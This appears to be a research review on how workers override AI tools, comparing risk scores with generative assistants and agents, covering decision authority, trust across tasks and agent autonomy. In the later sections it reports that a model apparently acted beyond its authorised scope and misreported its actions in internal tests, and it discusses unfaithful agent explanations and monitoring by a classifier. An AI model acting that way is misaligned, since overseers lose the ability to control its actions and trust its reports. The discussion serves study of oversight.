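Employers seem slow to change their rules on who may decide, even when the work changes quickly. All the inspection departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed left inspectors considerable authority. The Dutch hospital that introduced drafting software still required clinicians to review every reply. One software company told its engineers to double their output. People there reviewed a shrinking share of code changes, but the company began approving some automatically only late on.

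Allegheny County did things in the opposite order. It introduced its rule for high scores along with the tool, but practice only partly followed, and staff still closed many of the flagged reports.

A vendor can also move quickly. In a single day, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new coding sessions on several plans. But many users had already stopped approving each command, so the change partly followed what they were already doing.

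Formal rights therefore lag mainly where changing them means renegotiating someone's job, which takes much more effort than changing a threshold or default setting. The pattern may also look more general than it is, because researchers can count overrides only where a person still has the right to override. Studies of overrides leave out employers that have already handed the decision to software.

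### Differences between people

People differ widely in how much they rely on either kind of tool. Some of Alibaba's support workers never used the assistant's suggestions, while others used one in every chat. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, differences between people explained far more of the variation in an agent's autonomy than differences between activities did.

Judges vary in the same way when they use risk scores. These tools have had little or no effect on jailing before trial, which courts had expected them to reduce. Fogliato and colleagues report a consensus that this is largely because judges differ so much in how closely they follow the recommendations. In research they cite, judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened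 the racial gap in detention.

Boston is an exception. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors there differed little in how closely they followed the lists, but moderate differences would have been hard to detect with only about 20 visits per inspector.

Employers should care more about how well people override a tool than about how often they do it. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used relevant private information more and overreacted less to highly salient events.

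A court that banned overrides would lose the good ones along with the bad. It could instead allow overrides only by judges who make them well, but it would first have to identify those judges. Suppose half of an ordinary judge's overrides are right, compared with 60% of a good judge's. After 25 overrides, chance alone could move either figure by about 20 percentage points, and narrowing that margin to five points takes about 400 overrides. Many outcomes are also unknown, because a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial.

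For generative AI, there is good evidence that people differ in their use of it, but hardly any that they differ in their skill at overriding it. In the simulation with faulty drafts, one of the 20 physicians addressed all four errors, but that could easily be luck. If every physician had the same one-in-three chance of catching each error, roughly the average rate, there would be a 22% chance that at least one caught all four.

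### Rules compared with accuracy

Boston's pilot allows a rough comparison between improving a tool and changing how people use it. Glaeser and colleagues conclude in their working paper that managing who has the authority to decide may matter at least as much as investing in more sophisticated algorithms.

The point estimates support them. The more sophisticated algorithm's picks turned up only 0.15 more weighted violations per visit than the simple average's picks, while visiting everyone's picks at the same rate would have added about 1.1. But the gap between the algorithms is so uncertain that better data might reverse this comparison.

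Other cases show that rules matter when the software stays the same. In Yan's experiment, participants blocked more of an assistant's overreach when they decided on every action than when they set rules in advance. In Denmark, workers were much more likely to use chatbots if their employers encouraged it. Neither study varied the software's accuracy, so neither shows that rules matter as much as accuracy. Accuracy evidently matters too, since Stanford's clinicians tended to discard drafts with more errors.

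The effect of a tool's accuracy may also depend on the rules for ignoring its advice. Suppose staff make 60 correct decisions out of 100, and a better model raises this to 62 if they can ignore it freely but to 70 if they have to give a reason. To measure this difference, an employer would have to test two versions of a tool under each of two rules. The nine cases support a more modest claim, that an employer cannot predict a tool's effect from its accuracy alone.

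### Why a firm might leave the decision to a person

A firm may have reason to let its staff decide even when the software would choose better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the superior an AI that investigates for her. The firm first gives the final decision to either the worker or the AI. The worker then chooses how hard to investigate, and the one without the final say reports what it has found.

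The worker has more reason to investigate a case when she makes the decision. If the AI decides, her findings count only in cases the AI cannot solve, so she may "fall asleep at the wheel". In this model, "learning" means finding out about the case at hand, though the same incentive might also affect whether people keep up their skills.

Suppose a support worker and an AI both look for a way to settle an unusual complaint. The best solution for the firm is worth $100 to it. The worker prefers another solution, which is worth $80 to the firm, and she would personally benefit only half as much from the $100 solution. If neither of them finds a solution, the firm gets nothing. Without an AI, she would find one 60% of the time.

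Let *E* be the chance that the AI finds the best solution, and *e* the chance that the worker finds one. If the cost of her effort rises with the square of *e*, she chooses:

$$e_{\text{worker decides}} = 0.6(1 - 0.5E) \qquad\qquad e_{\text{AI decides}} = 0.6(1 - E)$$

When the worker decides, the firm earns 80 dollars if she finds a solution. If she doesn't, she accepts the AI's solution when it has one. When the AI decides, the firm earns 100 dollars if the AI finds a solution and otherwise relies on hers. The firm's average earnings are therefore:

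$$80e + 100E(1-e) \;\text{ if the worker decides} \qquad\qquad 100E + 80e(1-E) \;\text{ if the AI decides}$$

| | AI succeeds in 50% of cases | AI succeeds in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds a solution, if she decides | 45% | 36% |
| Worker finds a solution, if the AI decides | 30% | 12% |
| Firm earns, if the worker decides | 63.50 dollars | 80.00 dollars |
| Firm earns, if the AI decides | 62.00 dollars | 81.92 dollars |

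With the weaker AI, the firm earns slightly more by letting the worker decide, because her extra effort makes up for her picking the less valuable solution whenever she finds one. The firm earns the same under both arrangements when the AI succeeds in two-thirds of cases, and above that point the AI should decide.

Athey and colleagues also show that a firm may be better off with a less reliable AI, or with none. If this worker were keen enough to find a solution every time on her own, the firm would earn $80 without an AI. With an AI that succeeded half the time, it would earn at most $72.50, because she would leave too much to the AI. The firm would gain from the AI only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time. Under some conditions, the firm could even gain from an AI biased towards solutions the worker dislikes, because she would work harder to avoid needing its advice.

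None of the nine cases tests whether people investigate harder when they have the final say. To test this, an employer would have to randomly give some workers the final decision and others only an advisory role. The limited evidence suggests that having the final say is not enough to make people investigate. Anthropic's paid testers could refuse any command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. In the model's terms, they had little to gain from finding out what a command did.

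Other theory predicts that decisions will move away from front-line staff. In Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim's *Strategic automation and decision making authority*, greater access to automation leads firms to centralise decisions. Economic theory therefore gives no general reason to expect people to keep their current decision rights.

### Adding errors that look right

The AI in the worked example gives no answer when it has no solution, whereas a language model often answers anyway. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose workers handle routine problems and pass harder ones to experts. In this firm, generative AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, and somebody has to spend time checking and correcting its output. Workers can check only output within their own expertise.

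Adding plausible errors to the complaint example changes who should decide. Suppose the AI finds the best solution 80% of the time and otherwise proposes a bad one that costs the firm 40 dollars. If the AI decides, the firm earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72 dollars, because the AI never leaves a case to the worker. If the worker decides, still finds her own solution 36% of the time, and uses the AI's proposal otherwise, the firm earns 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 72 = 74.88 dollars. If the AI had the same 80% success rate but proposed nothing in the other cases, the firm would earn more by letting the AI decide.

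Xu and colleagues focus on whom the firm should hire. If AI takes over workers' routine tasks, the firm hires fewer workers but wants them to know more, so they can check its output. If AI instead extends what workers can do, or supports the experts, the firm can hire workers who know less. In every version, the number of workers per expert falls and then rises as AI improves, so firms may need their senior staff for longer than they expect.

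Several of these assumptions seem to hold for both agents and assistants. Agents' mistakes can look harmless, and the testers rarely stopped the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed. Checking also takes time, which the overloaded code reviewers were short of. It requires knowledge too, but knowledge doesn't guarantee a successful check, since the physicians who missed errors in drafts had plenty of it.

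The assumption that people do the checking is less likely to hold for agents. Someone can read a draft before it is used, but an agent with standing permissions may delete a file before anyone has looked, and in auto mode another model does most of the checking. Athey and colleagues also assume that the AI's reports are verifiable and that it chooses what the firm prefers. But Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from its classifier because they might be misleading, and agents sometimes go beyond what the user asked for. A model of agents would therefore need to account for actions that nobody can undo, as well as for the time people spend checking.

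### How well people and AI perform together

If people were good at deciding when to follow software, a person with an AI should do at least as well as either of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

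| Combination compared with | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, much as inspectors and hiring managers do. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the apparent gain on those tasks could be zero or a small loss. There is firmer evidence that combinations did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks.

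It mattered more whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining them produced better results than either alone when people were better (+0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the software. They describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people sorted bird pictures with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but the two together were only 69% accurate.

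The hotel result also shows why performance is a poor measure of who decides. People who let the AI decide a random 78% of cases and relied on themselves in the rest would have averaged 69% (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55). People who considered every case but often chose badly between their own answer and the AI's could have averaged the same while keeping control of every decision.

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the analysis provides little evidence about what happens when software decides. It also predates the agents that now write code and answer customers. But the shortfall persisted with newer tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the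 AI alone, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues do not repeat the earlier claim about creation tasks.

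AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. The result therefore seems fairly robust, though a larger independent check would help. Like the earlier analysis, the 2026 analysis measures performance, not who controlled the decision.

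Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. Without feedback, people may find an explanation convincing whether or not it is correct.

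These comparisons are between different experiments, so they do not prove that feedback caused the improvement. Hoffman and colleagues suggested feedback as a remedy for hiring managers who make too many exceptions, but did not test it. An employer could test this with either kind of tool by telling a random half of its staff how their overrides turned out, then checking whether that half's later overrides were right more often than the other half's.

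## How generality, autonomy and opacity change the result

Most of the findings that held for both kinds of tool concern a person deciding whether to accept what software proposes. Those findings could be less applicable to assistants and agents, which differ from risk scores in three ways. One system serves many tasks, an agent can act before anyone has reviewed the action, and it can be hard to establish why the agent acted. Vendors also change models and default settings quickly, so a field study may describe a product that no longer exists by the time the study is published.

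### Trust that spreads from one task to another

When Allegheny County adopted its risk score, it also decided what the score would be used for. An employer that provides a general-purpose assistant leaves much of that choice to its workers, who decide which tasks to give it, often knowing only how well it did on different tasks.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how people make that leap. A narrow tool faces a fixed mix of questions, so its accuracy on a suitable test is a fair guide to its accuracy in use. The questions a general model faces depend on where people expect it to succeed, so its performance in use is:

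$$\sum_{x} h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a question, *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the proportion of questions people give the model that are *x*.

A better model can therefore do worse in practice. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who uses the first model only for arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If she assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

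Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people's reasoning about questions from 79 tasks. Each person estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), people made such predictions well for other humans but much worse for language models.

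The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these judgements and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when trusting a wrong answer was as bad as doubting a right one, but worst when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer.

The study is good evidence that people trust language models with questions the models get wrong, but its second result is poor evidence that more capable models make this worse. At the 99% setting, all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392. Scores at that setting depend almost entirely on how confident people would be in wrong answers, and making fewer mistakes barely improves a model's score. This confidence is estimated at a little over 60% for every model. The models are also now several generations old.

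Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. On a set of school maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder.

Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best strategy was to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. But 34% of the participants who saw a humanlike version of the AI ended up choosing it for both, compared with 15% of those who saw it presented as a "black box".

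This mistake did fairly little harm. With ten problems of each kind, the best arrangement would solve 14.4 on average, the AI alone 13.2 and humans alone 10.1. Over-reliance would harm an employer much more if the AI failed badly at one of the tasks.

### What newer experiments found

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether trust carries over between tasks. They had 240 people use one system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted its answers to set its accuracy on each task. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, her estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

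A worker who thinks an assistant is right about grammar 90% of the time, instead of 60%, would therefore start out trusting its travel plans 9 to 12 points more. Some carry-over seems sensible, since a model that is good at one task may well be good at others, although Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would start afresh. The bigger worry is that, within each task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified.

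A second experiment is somewhat reassuring. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex of the ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

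Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Dreyfuss and Raux's account would not predict such a small gap. But participants saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid, which office workers seldom get. All the tasks also involved diagrams, so the experiment can't show whether success with diagrams would lead people to trust the tool with a budget.

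Neither experiment repeats the survey by Vafa and colleagues with current models. But there is some evidence that how hard people find a problem is still a poor guide to whether newer models will get it wrong. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to predict which maths competition problems it would fail. The correlation between these predictions and how hard students had found the problems fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the researchers made the model reason more. More reasoning also made the model more accurate, so workers may have fewer errors to catch but find it harder to guess where they are.

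Asking the model where it is reliable doesn't solve the problem. The 2025 paper *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested models on 1,140 coding tasks with extended reasoning switched off. All of them overestimated how often they would succeed, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do.

Workers may also underestimate how widely they use a general tool. In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants given that task used it. An employer that asked staff which tasks they planned to give an assistant could miss much of its actual use.

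### When a general model does one job

Generality may be a minor problem when an employer deploys a model for a single task. GPT-4 can do many things, but the Dutch hospital used it only to draft replies to patients. Clinicians there could learn how good those drafts were, much as hotline workers learn how good a risk score is. Generality matters more for AI office assistants and for chatbots that workers choose themselves.

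Employers may also be able to predict where a general model will succeed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method, published in *Nature*, that rates tasks on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning they require. Researchers build a profile of a model's abilities from its results on rated tasks, then use that profile to predict whether it will succeed on a new task. An employer could then treat an assistant as a set of narrower tools, each with a known reliability.

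Rating tasks on the profile's 18 dimensions would help an employer decide which ones to approve. A worker with an email to write won't rate it first, so somebody would have to turn the profile into simple advice. The profile predicts whether the model will be right, not whether the worker will notice when it is wrong. To predict whether workers will notice, an employer could reweight the override rates from older studies by type of task, but only for the types those studies covered.

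### Actions taken before anyone looks

A hotline worker who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it before anyone acts on it. If an agent acts first, the person using it can only try to undo the action, which helps much less when the agent has deleted a file or paid a customer. This is clearest with coding agents, because standing permissions and automatic review let most commands run without a person seeing them.

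Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, a task with 30 actions has a 26% chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰). A person who checks only the finished work may find no sign of the harm.

One objection is that software acted alone long before there were agents. Banks have let it decline suspicious card payments and decide on loan applications, with no employee looking at each case.

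The findings about overrides come from settings where a person still made the decision, so they aren't good evidence about agents that decide on their own. For some agents, automatic credit and fraud decisions are a better precedent than Boston's inspectors. The relevant evidence would be how many customers the software wrongly refused, how much money it lost, and how often people appealed successfully.

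How far that precedent applies depends on the agent's freedom. A fraud system might approve a payment, decline it or refer it to an employee. The bank can set a threshold for each response and count the outcomes. Much the same is true of an agent that can only pay or refuse refunds below 100 dollars.

An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of four steps has 10,000 possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Most of those sequences will never have occurred before, so the employer has no record of how they turn out.

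A fraud system also can't act outside its task. It may decline the wrong payment, but it can't search the customer's email for evidence. An agent can use a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended, which is why Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to separate what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the new model's release in September 2026, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

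Employers can still make an agent wait. They can require approval for expensive actions, or have the agent work on a copy of the data until someone accepts the result. They can also add checks partway through a task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end.

These measures return a decision to a person, so some of the older evidence applies again. Developers challenge an agent's plans fairly often, much as inspectors and clinicians disregard a tool's proposals. But an approval step makes little difference if the person approves nearly everything without reading it, so an employer can't assume that adding one makes an agent comparable to a risk score.

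### Explanations that may not give the reason

Allegheny's staff didn't know how their tool weighted a family's records, and many commercial risk scores are secret. Researchers could still study the Allegheny score closely because it was a single number with a fixed meaning. They could recalculate it from correct records and compare it with what investigators later found. An agent is harder to study this way because its output may be a payment in one case and a deleted file in the next, and it may take different steps when given the same request again.

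Unlike a bare score, an agent provides a written account of what it is doing and why. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners base their understanding of agents largely on what they can see, including logs, file changes and this written reasoning. The practitioners were less sure how the agents made decisions or used data.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the action. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. A worker who approves a refund because of one is relying on an argument for the refund generated by the same software that proposed the refund.

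Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning for problems that people found harder, but that the length did not track whether the model succeeded. A reviewer who checked only the longest reasoning would tend to pick problems that people find hard, and could miss many that the model got wrong. The result does not show whether the content of the reasoning was faithful.

Rai reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose which actions it had taken. This is a more basic problem than a doubtful reason, which a reviewer can work around if she knows what happened. But these were internal tests of an unreleased model, and the report gives no rate, so they don't show how often agents at work misreport their actions.

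An employer could test faithfulness directly on old cases. Suppose it gives an agent 100 refund requests, then gives it the same requests with one added detail, that the customer is a journalist. If the agent pays 60 of the first set and 80 of the second, the detail changed at least 20 decisions. If only five of its explanations mention the customer's job, at least 15 decisions changed because of something the explanation left out. (The employer would need to repeat each request several times, since an agent's answers can vary by chance.)

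All this arguably matters less than it seems, because people's explanations can be unfaithful too. Boston's inspectors said they skipped some restaurants because of distance, but Glaeser and colleagues checked this against the inspectors' trips and found that it often wasn't true. An employer can likewise check an agent's explanations against its log, which may record every command. In an experiment by Anthropic, the company's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands without receiving the agent's explanations.

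People can also audit a tool's outcomes without knowing why it produced them, if similar cases recur. A shop whose agent settles 2,000 refunds a month can have someone check a random 400, as it would for a fraud score. A manager who asks an assistant for one budget plan a year has no such set of cases to check. Opacity is therefore most harmful when a tool is also used for many different tasks.

### Studies of products that have since changed

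Boston's inspectors tested the risk rankings in 2016, and the evaluation appeared in 2024. The delay did little harm because a city could still adopt a very similar ranking. The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeared in 2025, but it evaluated a GPT-3 assistant that the company had introduced mainly in 2020 and 2021, and few firms would choose that model now.

Dreyfuss and Raux still used ChatGPT 3.5 results in a February 2025 version of their paper. They acknowledge that these results do not describe the best models, but argue that the mismatch between AI performance and human difficulty remains. Testing the latest model is hard because new ones are released so often. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month.

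Changes to default settings affect decision rights more directly. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026. Twelve of them used Claude Code, which made automatic review the default on several plans that August. The interviews may still describe how people respond to approval prompts, but many developers will now see far fewer prompts. A firm that accepted the new default gave up a human approval step, perhaps without anyone there considering it.

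People's trust may also lag behind changes in the software. If they revise their estimates of its accuracy half as much as they should, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a worker whose evidence justified moving from 60% to 80% would stop at 70%. If the vendor replaced the model every few months, her trust might always reflect a mixture of old versions. This is a guess, since the experiment was short and the system's accuracy on each task never changed.

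The reasons people accept or reject a proposal probably change more slowly than the rates at which they do so. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. Biswas and colleagues found a similar habit with a different system three years later. Aghion and Tirole's 1997 description of an overloaded superior still fits a code reviewer in 2026. Narrow tools change too, as Allegheny's did when the county dropped one of its two models and added new defaults.

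Employers can also measure the effect of an update. A firm could keep a random tenth of its staff on the old version for a month and compare how often each group rewrites drafts or refuses actions. If the rates barely differ, older studies of the tool are still useful. Some vendors may not allow both versions to run at once, and then the firm can only compare the months before and after the update.

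### Ranking the four differences

None of these studies varied all four differences separately, so any ranking is a judgement. For agents, the order below seems most reasonable.

| Rank | Difference | Effect on a prediction from studies of risk scores | What would improve the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | There may be no human decision to predict | Evidence from other automatic decisions, or a rule that makes the agent wait |
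| 2 | Generality | The mix of tasks changes, and trust from one task affects the next | Separate measurements for each common task |
| 3 | Speed of change | Measured rates go out of date | New measurements after an update |
| 4 | Opacity | It is harder to tell whether an override was right | Audits of outcomes, and tests that change one detail |

Autonomy matters most because it can remove the event that the older studies measured, a person's choice to accept or override a recommendation. If an agent runs commands that a developer never sees, she has no chance to refuse them, so an inspector's override rate cannot predict her refusal rate, even after researchers adjust for the type of case. With a more general tool, a person can still be in charge, but her earlier experience is a less reliable guide. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring each task separately.

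Ranking speed third and opacity fourth is a closer call. Speed ranks higher because an update can make every measured rate wrong at once, and a new default can change who has the right to approve an action overnight. Opacity was already present when Allegheny's staff resisted wrong scores, so it doesn't prevent people from exercising judgement. Opacity would rank higher if agents often misreported their actions and employers had no independent log to check them against.

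For assistants, generality becomes the main concern. Autonomy hardly weakens the comparison with risk scores, because a drafted reply has no effect until somebody sends it. If an employer has confined the assistant to one kind of draft, generality matters little too, and the main reason to distrust an old override rate is the speed of change. The employer could check whether that rate still holds by looking at a few weeks of its own logs.
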